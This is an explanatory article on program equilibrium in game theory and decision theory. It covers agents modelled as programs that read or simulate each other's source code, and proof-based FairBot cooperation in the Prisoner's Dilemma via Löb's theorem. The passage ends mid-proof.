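# Modelling agents as computer programs: what it offers decision theory and embedded agency, and what it costs

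## What does it mean to model an agent as a program?

In game theory and decision theory, an agent is anything that makes a choice, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Most work in these fields describes an agent by its beliefs and preferences. A smaller literature, which economists began in the 1980s, treats an agent as a computer program whose output is its choice. Other programs can read its source code, run it or prove theorems about it. Programs that read each other before acting can reach outcomes that ordinary players cannot, the best-known being cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have also used the model to state puzzles about predictors exactly and to study agents that reason about themselves.

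The usual agent of decision theory has a list of available acts, a probability for each state the world might be in, and a utility for each outcome. It picks an act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of what the act would bring about in that state. This description doesn't cover how the agent arrives at its choice. Sugden (1991) reports that some economists view rationality as just consistency among choices, which leaves little need to ask how the agent chooses. The theory also treats the agent as free to take any act on the list, and the calculation only ranks the acts.

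When an agent is modelled as a program, its source code and input together determine what it does, unless it randomizes. The program need not contain any probabilities or utilities; a single line that outputs "defect" is a complete agent. When utilities are involved, they usually belong to the person who wrote the program, so *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) separates the game that designers play when they choose programs from the game that the programs then play. A designer can choose among many programs, but a given deterministic program can produce only one of the available acts for a given input, which makes it hard to say what the program "would have got" by acting otherwise.

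### Program, policy and process

People often use the word "program" loosely, which causes trouble in this subject. Here, a program is a finite string of symbols in some programming language. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation. The physical process is what happens in a particular machine, at a particular time, when it runs the program. Here are two short programs in Python. The input n is a whole number, such as the number of characters in the opponent's source code, and the outputs C and D stand for "cooperate" and "defect".

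```
def by_division(n):
    return "C" if n % 2 == 0 else "D"

def by_subtraction(n):
    while n > 1:
        n = n - 2
    return "C" if n == 0 else "D"
```

The program `by_division` divides n by 2 and checks the remainder, while `by_subtraction` repeatedly subtracts 2 until 0 or 1 is left. Both cooperate when n is even and defect when n is odd, so they have the same policy but different texts. An opponent that responds only to behaviour must treat them alike, but one that compares texts can cooperate with `by_division` and defect against `by_subtraction`.

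The processes differ too. On a file of a million characters, `by_subtraction` runs its loop half a million times. If the rules of the game stop every program after a hundred thousand steps, it gives no answer on that file while `by_division` does, so the two no longer share a policy. A text can also run on several machines at once, or on a faulty machine that departs from it. The standard model leaves all this out and assumes that the text a program reads is the text its opponent really runs, and that the machine runs it correctly. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz treats the computer as a tool for working out which actions the programs select, and notes that it need not be the authority that carries them out.

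### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the case for defection

Tennenholtz illustrates the game with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, yet each does best of all by keeping it closed while the other opens it. Opening the space is cooperation and keeping it closed is defection. With Row's payoff first in each cell, the numbers are:

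| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Row gains one unit by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that standard treatments assume the players are rational and know this about each other, and that two such players both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone) and that defection has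 the better worst-case payoff.

Howard traces an opposing argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in 1966. If Row and Column are both completely rational and in the same situation, they will reason alike, just as two good students who do the same sum get the same answer. So they will both cooperate or both defect, and Row should cooperate. Howard calls this "clearly an unusual argument". The writer Douglas Hofstadter later named the idea "superrationality" and thought that knowledge of similar mental abilities was enough to support it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe that claim as controversial, "to say the least".

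The argument's force depends on one's decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility given the news that one has chosen it, so it counts what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Functional decision theory recommends the output that would have the best results if every run and every accurate prediction of the agent's decision procedure gave that output. The evidential and functional theories favour cooperating with an exact copy of oneself, but causal decision theory still favours defection because one's act has no effect on the copy's.

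To address this without wading into "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation", Howard replaced the people with programs and dropped the assumption that they are rational. The question then becomes what each program does when it reads the other's code, which has a definite answer.

### The program game

Take any ordinary two-player game as the base game. Player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂, neither player having seen the other's program. Each program then receives the text of the other as its input and outputs an action in the base game. Write p₁(p₂) for the output of p₁ when it reads p₂. In the compact form that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses, player i's payoff is

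Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff function in the base game. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if there is no program q with U₁(q, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and no program q with U₂(p₁, q) > U₂(p₁, p₂). In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz also lets a program output probabilities for the actions, in which case the payoffs are expected payoffs.

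A program that always defects forms a program equilibrium with a copy of itself, because a player who submits anything else still faces defection and gets at most 0. A program that always cooperates does not, because a player who switches to constant defection gets 3 instead of 2. Both programs ignore the opponent's source code. The simplest program that uses it is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own.

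Once programs use their input, the dominance argument no longer determines which program to submit. In the base game, Column's action stays fixed while Row compares her two options. In the program game, Column's program reads Row's, so changing the text of Row's program can change Column's action. Defection still dominates cooperation among actions, but a program that always defects does not dominate the other programs.

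The definition has a gap, since some programs never halt. If two programs each run the other on their own code to see what it does, they run each other forever, and p₁(p₂) has no value. Researchers have closed the gap in several ways. Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts, while Howard requires an answer within a set time or number of steps. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action to take if the machine never halts or outputs something that is not an action. Oesterheld allows the same device, with defection as a possible default. Rubinstein concedes that his assumption is arbitrary, and he shows that in some games the choice of default actions affects whether a machine can give a best response to every possible opponent.

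Players are modelled as programs because, as Rubinstein explains, they cannot be modelled as arbitrary rules for responding to each other. Suppose a player's type is a rule that assigns C or D to every type the player might meet, and every such rule is a type. If there were n types, there would be 2ⁿ rules, which is more than n. Georg Cantor proved the corresponding fact for infinite sets, so the set of types would have to be larger than itself. Programs avoid this contradiction because each is a finite text, so one can list them all in order, and most conceivable rules have no program that computes them.

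### How a program can refer to its own code

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's text with its own, and it is not obvious that it can. A program cannot simply contain a complete quotation of itself, because the instructions around the quotation would make the program longer than the quotation.

Howard first gives the solution in English, as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that any incoming text begins with the words in the quotation marks, and that the remainder is those same words in quotation marks. The reader carries out the first copy and uses the second as data for the comparison. Only an exact copy of the whole text passes. Howard's BASIC program has 37 lines: 18 lines of instructions, 18 that repeat them as data, and one that marks the end.

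Programmers call a program that reproduces its own source code a quine, and the technique quining. The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem. For any program F that takes two inputs, there is a program p that, on every input y, gives the same result as F does on the source code of p and y. A programmer can therefore write an agent as if it received its own source code as an input, and the theorem guarantees an equivalent program that doesn't need that input. CliqueBot is the program p we get when F outputs C if its two inputs are identical and D otherwise. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart for formulas of arithmetic, and Barasz and colleagues use it in the same way.

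Because of these results, it matters little whether the rules of a program game give each program its own code. Oesterheld assumes for convenience that they do, and notes that all his results hold without the assumption. Rubinstein does not make this assumption, because he finds it less natural to suppose that a player has a description of itself. The underlying idea is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs, including itself, can read. Tennenholtz traces this idea to John von Neumann's early work on computer design.

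### Proof, soundness and the box

A program that has read its opponent's code still has to predict what the opponent will do. It could run the code, though it might then run forever, or it could search for a proof of how the opponent will act.

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a machine to check any supposed proof line by line. This literature usually uses Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms concern the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A theory of numbers can deal with programs because one can encode any text as a number, called its Gödel number after the logician Kurt Gödel. "Program p outputs C when it reads program q" then becomes a statement about numbers. Critch and colleagues stress the advantage that the proofs do not depend on the agents' programming language, and the two agents can even use different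 ones.

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. An agent that acts on proofs needs a sound one. If a program cooperates only when it has proved, in a sound system, that its opponent cooperates with it, then the program is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. With an unsound system, the program might find a "proof" that the opponent cooperates, cooperate in return, and get −1 because the opponent defects.

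Logicians write □A to mean "A is provable in T", where T is a sufficiently strong theory such as PA (the notation here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*). □A is a statement about proofs, and PA can itself express and sometimes prove such statements. PA ⊢ A also means that PA proves A, but it is a statement about PA made from outside the theory.

A statement A is easy to confuse with □A, the statement that PA proves A. For example, let A be the false statement "DefectBot cooperates with X", where DefectBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for the program that always defects and X is some opponent. PA proves that A is false, because this follows directly from DefectBot's code. But PA does not prove ¬□A, the statement that PA has no proof of A. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that PA has no proof of some statement amounts to proving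 that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do that unless it is inconsistent. The stronger system PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove ¬□A. Agents that need to establish what an opponent will fail to prove must therefore reason in the stronger system.

### Where the model came from

In an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions", the economist R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was going to press.

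Ken Binmore turned to computing machines because he was worried about the foundations of game theory. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he complained that it was easy to name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which moves reveal information, each with a serious case behind it. The second part of the paper (1988) explored what it takes to model "rational players" as computing machines. He supposed that the machines exchange their Gödel numbers before play or, in an image Howard credits to him, wear them on their foreheads. Unlike others, Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, even though, as Barasz and colleagues point out, he had described a setting in which it can be an equilibrium.

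Rubinstein included the machine game in a book on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited reasoning ability. Six years later, Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium with Internet software agents in mind, such as programs that bid for people in online auctions.

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that asks what an agent is and how it should reason about a world that includes it, took up the model for other purposes. Barasz and colleagues say their work was inspired by philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory. Philosophers had proposed these alternatives for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice. Barasz and colleagues regard a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other as analogous to that problem. The model suits such questions partly because it is precise. "Column's source code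 is identical to mine" is either true or false and has consequences one can prove, whereas "Column is very similar to me" can mean almost anything. The model also allows self-reference. Reasoning about an opponent who is reasoning about you seems circular, but when both agents are programs, one can write out the reasoning and check whether it reaches a definite result.

It is not always easy to guess what a program will do. Critch and colleagues describe a few-line program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, under a set length, that its opponent will defect. They ask what happens when it meets a copy of itself, and grade the exercise "difficult".

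## What can players gain by comparing or running each other's code?

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In Python, with `me` standing for the program's own source code, it takes two lines:

```
def clique_bot(opponent, me):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

If Row and Column both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program while Column keeps CliqueBot, the texts differ, so Column's program defects. Row then gets 0 if her program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The same is true for Column, so two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, so its owner never gets less than 0.

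### One comment is enough to break it

Suppose Column adds a comment such as `# Column's version` to his copy. The computer skips comments when it runs a program, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 0 instead of 2.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld illustrates this weakness with two programmers who have the same idea but word it differently. One writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The programs defect against each other because their texts differ. Oesterheld grants that players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text. That is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and the programs do more than play one Prisoner's Dilemma.

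A player could loosen the comparison. Stripping out comments first is safe, because they don't affect what the program does. Looser tests are riskier. Filan took part in a tournament where many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament whose winner, he thinks, contained such a string but defected anyway. No test can be perfect, because by Rice's theorem, a standard result about computability, no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they have the same policy.

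The definition of program equilibrium does not account for two players who intend the same thing but write different code. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist who visited his conference poster found it strange that researchers call some programs more robust than others without a formal solution concept to support the claim. Oesterheld agrees that robustness is still an intuitive notion.

### Punishment written into the program

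CliqueBot consists of a target (cooperate) and a punishment for anyone who submits a different text (defect). Tennenholtz extended this design to every finite game with any number of players. His result uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest expected payoff the others can hold her to if each of them picks a mixed strategy (a probability for each available action) and she then makes her best reply.

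The theorem states that a list of payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that the players would get those payoffs on average from some set of mixed strategies in which each randomizes independently of the others.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least her minimax payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best reply then earns her 0, so each player's minimax payoff is 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y, Row expects 3y − x and Column expects 3x − y. The theorem therefore allows every pair of probabilities for which neither expected payoff is negative, including full cooperation, full defection and many pairs in between.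 In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a lopsided case in which one player always cooperates and the other does so 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 0.8 and the second 2.4. The first player accepts this because any other program would earn her at most 0. If the second player cooperated less than a third of the time, the first would do better by defecting.

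Players can support a given outcome by all submitting the same program. Its text contains the target strategy for every player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies that hold her to her minimax payoff. When the program runs for player 3, for example, it compares the other players' program texts with its own in order. If it finds a mismatch, it plays player 3's part in punishing that program's owner. If every text matches, it plays player 3's part in the target. A lone deviator faces everyone else's minimax strategies, so she gets no more than her minimax payoff, and the target already gave her at least that much.

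The other half of the theorem is that no equilibrium gives a player less than her minimax payoff. With two players, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees her at least that payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who was getting less could do better by submitting a program that ignores its input and plays that strategy.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. In a game played once, a program can punish a deviation in the same round because it reads the other programs before it acts. The threat is credible even though minimax strategies can hurt the punisher too. A person who saw that another player had deviated might prefer not to punish it, but here the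 player submitted her program before she knew of any deviation and can't change it afterwards.

The theorem supports both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and it doesn't determine which one the players should choose. It also requires the programs' texts to match exactly, so in an n-player game a stray comment in one player's program triggers the punishment.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

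A program that reads another program is a kind of conditional commitment, and two conditional commitments can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers who each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to mismatching, no outcome satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy them.

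The trouble arises when each player's action depends on the other's. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment device respond to the opponent's device rather than to the action that device selects. An acceptable advertisement must fix a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. "We will match the price printed in our competitor's advertisement" is acceptable because the price can be read directly from the competitor's advertisement. CliqueBot is acceptable too, because its action depends only on the text of the other player's program.

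Kalai and colleagues use devices of this kind to prove a stronger folk theorem for two players. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomizing independently, while theirs also covers payoffs that require a shared lottery. Suppose two players can each fight for something or relinquish it. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. A fair coin that decides who fights would give each player 5 on average. Without a shared coin, if each fights with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3.125, the highest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem covers.

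The players can generate the shared random draw themselves. Each submits a device that specifies the lottery she wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lottery descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as the draw. If one player picks her number uniformly at random, the draw is uniform whatever number the other picks, so when both do this, neither can bias the draw alone. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback action, which its owner has drawn at random from her minimax strategy. The players do all their randomizing before they submit their devices. Tennenholtz misses these outcomes because he considers only equilibria in which each player chooses a single program without randomizing.

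Commitments are voluntary in this construction, because each player can instead choose a device that plays an ordinary action and reveals nothing about which one. But the players still need to name the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office full of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both parties sign it. They think people will usually manage to agree on a lottery if they can talk first.

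### Two programs that run each other

A player who cares about what the opponent's program does, not how it is written, can have her own program run it. The obvious design runs the opponent's program with her own program's source code as input and copies the resulting action, so comments and spacing no longer matter. If only one player uses this design and the other knows it, the second player has an incentive to cooperate. Her program's action will be copied, so she gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

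When both players use it, their programs A and B run each other forever. A's run of B starts a new run of A, which starts another run of B, so no run ever returns an answer. The programs are like two players who each promise to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the programs, but the computation never reaches either. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, each player gets 0.

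If A is deterministic, the programs can't be made to stop simulating each other after ten rounds. Each run of A receives exactly the same input as the run of A above it, so A simulates either at every level or at none. Stopping partway requires something to differ between the levels, and a random draw at each level is enough.

### An exit with probability ε

That is the idea of Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own source code and copies the result. (The plain FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, where this one runs a simulation.) With ε set to 0.05, and with `run(opponent, me)` standing for a run of the opponent's program in which it reads the text `me`, the program is:

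```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent, me):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, me)
```

When two of these programs play each other, each run has a 5% chance of stopping the chain of simulations, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns C, the run that simulated it copies that C, and so on back to the original program. Both programs therefore always cooperate, though usually after a series of simulations. The expected number of runs, counting the original program, is 1/ε, or 20 here.

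To see whether cheating pays, suppose Row's opponent is an ε-grounded FairBot and her own program cooperates with it with probability p. The FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and copies a simulated run of Row's program the rest of the time, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Row gains 3 whenever the FairBot cooperates and pays 1 whenever her own program does. Her expected payoff is

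3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, Row's expected payoff rises with p, so she does best by always cooperating, which earns her 2. At exactly 2/3 she gets 2 whatever she does, so full cooperation is still a best reply. Above 2/3 the FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that she does better by defecting. Oesterheld states the same bound in his 2022 note and adds that the two players may use different values of ε. One value may be zero, since the chain of simulations ends as long as one program sometimes cooperates without simulating the other.

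The calculation depends on p being the same in the simulation as in the real game. Row would like her program to cooperate when the FairBot simulates it and defect in the real game. But the program receives the same two texts both times, so its input doesn't distinguish the two cases. If it randomizes, it does so with the same probabilities in both.

At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 0.15 against the FairBot, where cooperation would have earned 2. The FairBot's owner loses 0.05 on average in that match. So the program, unlike CliqueBot, is not quite unexploitable. A smaller ε reduces the loss and lengthens the computation in the same proportion:

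| ε | Expected runs against a copy | Payoff to a constant defector | Payoff to the FairBot's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.015 | −0.005 |

Filan finds the long chain of simulations wasteful. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, could recognise that the simulations between two such programs only pass a C upwards, and replace the whole chain with "cooperate".

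Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and the simulated move to the opponent's previous move. The same construction works for other two-player games. It starts with any strategy for the repeated game that needs only an opening move and a rule for reacting to the opponent's last action. The program plays the opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move. Oesterheld proves that this program inherits properties of the strategy, including how far an opponent can exploit it.

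However, many good strategies need a longer memory. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs to know its own last action. A program would have to start several simulations to recover this information, and it may then again fail to halt.

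### Why simulations multiply with three players

With three players, the natural extension is for each program to stop with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses this case. At ε = 0.05, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more, which makes 3.6 at the second level and nearly 7 at the third. The average number keeps growing because new branches appear faster than existing ones stop.

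Let h be the probability that the whole process halts. The program either stops at once, with probability ε, or runs two simulations that must both halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one when ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, h is 1/19, so the programs fail to halt about 95% of the time. Raising ε above one half would make them halt, but they would then cooperate outright more than half the time and barely respond to the other players.

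Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating one opponent chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, while a defector keeps 2. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting hurts everyone.

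They also give a game in which the culprit's identity matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate, everyone gets 6. A lone defector gains 5. If the other player defects in response, this lowers the offender's payoff by only 3, so player 1 must also take 3 from the offender to make defecting unprofitable. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's and finds that it defects. Player 2's program may be the offender, or it may have simulated player 3's program, found that it defects, and correctly defected in response. One simulation isn't enough for player 1's program to distinguish these cases, and if it punishes the wrong player, the offender receives the 3.

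### What shared random numbers restore

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations end together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and for now every program receives the same list. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it plays its opening move. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the list.

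Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before the first one below ε, so the real programs are in round three of an imaginary repeated game. They simulate every program using the list from 0.02 onward, where the count is zero and each program makes its opening move. They also simulate every program using the list from 0.31 onward, where each program is in round two and responds to the opening moves. The real programs then respond to both rounds. No simulation can go deeper than the list allows, so every program halts. Each program also has a full history of the earlier rounds, so Player 1's program can look up who defected first.

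With this device, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem. Once ε is small enough, simulating programs can achieve in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could reach with a shared lottery, provided each player gets strictly more than her minimax payoff. This goes further in one respect than Tennenholtz's theorem, which allows only independent randomizing. The equilibria also survive comments added to the code, because the programs respond to what the others do.

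In their plain form, the programs halt with probability 1 for small ε, but their expected running time is infinite because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Most of those simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

The larger assumption is that all the programs share a list of random numbers. Someone has to generate the list and give it to every program, and Filan says he believes in private randomness more than in public randomness.

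### What simulation cannot reach without them

If each program has only a private list of numbers, it can still simulate the others, but it has to feed them its own numbers. The simulation then shows what an opponent's program would do with those numbers, but the real opponent is using different ones.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the damage with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. (If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.) Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. If two do, the lawyer enforces an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9, whatever the third does. If only one does, the lawyer cannot stop a defector. Since any two pirates can hold the third to 9, the outcome of 10 each meets Tennenholtz's conditions. Programs that compare texts can therefore achieve it, and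 so can programs that simulate each other using a shared list.

With private lists, pirate 1 can cheat by using a program that defects if a certain number on its list is below 0.75. The number is far enough down the list to survive all the shortening. Pirate 2's program simulates hers with pirate 2's numbers. All of these simulations use the same number to decide, so she defects in every simulated round or in none. She defects in them with probability 3/4, independently of whether she really defects and of the result of pirate 3's simulations. The lawyers work only if both other programs hire one, which happens with probability 9/16. When pirate 1 defects, she gets 9 with probability 9/16 and 14 otherwise, or 11.19 on average. When she cooperates, she averages 9.44. Overall she averages 10.75, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66.

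Better simulating programs can sometimes close such gaps. In another of the paper's games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all of it, or be fair, returning $4 and keeping $2. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if that run is fair. If player 2's program is greedy a quarter of the time, player 2 receives the money with probability 3/4 and then keeps $3 on average. The expected payoff is $2.25, more than the $2 player 2 would earn by always being fair. But if player 1's program runs two simulations with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 can't earn more than $2 on average, however often its program is greedy. This works because player 2's program can simply output "fair" without simulating anyone, so the extra simulation doesn't start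 an infinite regress.

No such improvement exists for the pirates. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them, either on one another or on further simulationist programs. They prove that such programs cannot sustain 10 each without shared randomness, provided no program uses running for ever as a threat. The proof relies on a program's depth, which is the length of its longest chain of simulations on a given occasion. Depth depends on the program's random numbers, and a program can detect only deviations that occur at depths below its own.

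Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose the program defects whenever its depth is at least t. She gains 4 by defecting if the lawyers fail to appear and loses only 1 if they do. To deter her, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 can do the same with t + 1, and to deter him, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 at least three quarters of the time. This contradicts the choice of t as the greatest such depth.

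The pirates' punishment requires two programs to act on the same occasion, and private random numbers cannot coordinate them. When each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action, only the overall frequency of each action matters. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, again for payoffs strictly above minimax. One example is the game in which player 1 moves money between the other two, where private lists suffice if ε is below 1/6. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is another, since each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates herself. For games in general, nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulating programs can reach with private randomness alone.

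## How can two programs prove that both will cooperate?

Programs that simulate each other never finish unless they have a random exit. A program can instead predict its opponent by searching for a proof of what the opponent will output, without running it, just as a person can prove that a loop will print a thousand lines without running the loop. Barasz and colleagues worked out what this makes possible at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in April 2013.

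Their simplest program of this kind is FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. In the code below, `provable` stands for a search through every proof in PA, and `me` stands for FairBot's own source code.

```
def fair_bot(opponent, me):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

No computer can run this as it stands. PA has infinitely many proofs, so if the proof FairBot is looking for doesn't exist, its search never ends and it never reaches its last line. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic. X cooperates with Y if the formula X(Y) is true, and defects if it is false. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter paper by the same six researchers, instead lets the programs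 consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports correctly whether PA proves a statement. Real programs have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, which makes the mathematics messier.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it cooperates only with opponents that PA proves will cooperate with it. An opponent can therefore get at most 2, because getting 3 requires defecting while FairBot cooperates.

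### Why the outcome looks undetermined

When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on whether PA proves that the other cooperates. PA might prove that both cooperate, in which case they do. Or it might prove neither statement, in which case both defect. The second outcome is also consistent with PA being sound, because the statements it didn't prove would be false. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) calls this possibility a "circle of suspicion", in which each player defects because the other might.

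A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. It applies to PA and to any formal system that includes PA:

If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

The statement □A → A means "if PA proves A, then A is true". Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts this for every A, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves it only for those statements A that it also proves outright. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to saying that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's.

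The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then A is true". Assume that PA proves □A → A. PA can carry out every step of the following argument.

1. Suppose PA proves L. A machine can check that proof, so PA also proves the statement □L.
2. L and □L together give A, so PA proves A. This establishes □L → □A.
3. Combining step 2 with the assumption □A → A gives □L → A.
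4. But □L → A is what L states, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L. With step 3, this gives A.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that people usually read Löb's theorem as a negative result about when a system can prove that its own proofs are correct. But a programmer can put the theorem to use by writing code that makes □A → A true. Vladimir Slepnev gives an example in *AI cooperation in practice* (posted under the name Cousin it). His program searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof that the program itself returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if all the searches fail. Slepnev argues that the program returns 1, because the code guarantees that it returns 1 if there is a short enough proof that it does, and a version of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. If the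 program looked for 2 first, the same argument would show that it returns 2.

### Two FairBots with different code

Slepnev also found the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft that LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's code, if PA proves P then P is true. PA can prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

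That argument relies on the two programs being identical, so Barasz and colleagues give a second argument that doesn't. Suppose Row submits FairBot₁ and Column submits FairBot₂, two programs that were written separately. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This comes directly from the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves that FairBot₁ does, and vice versa.
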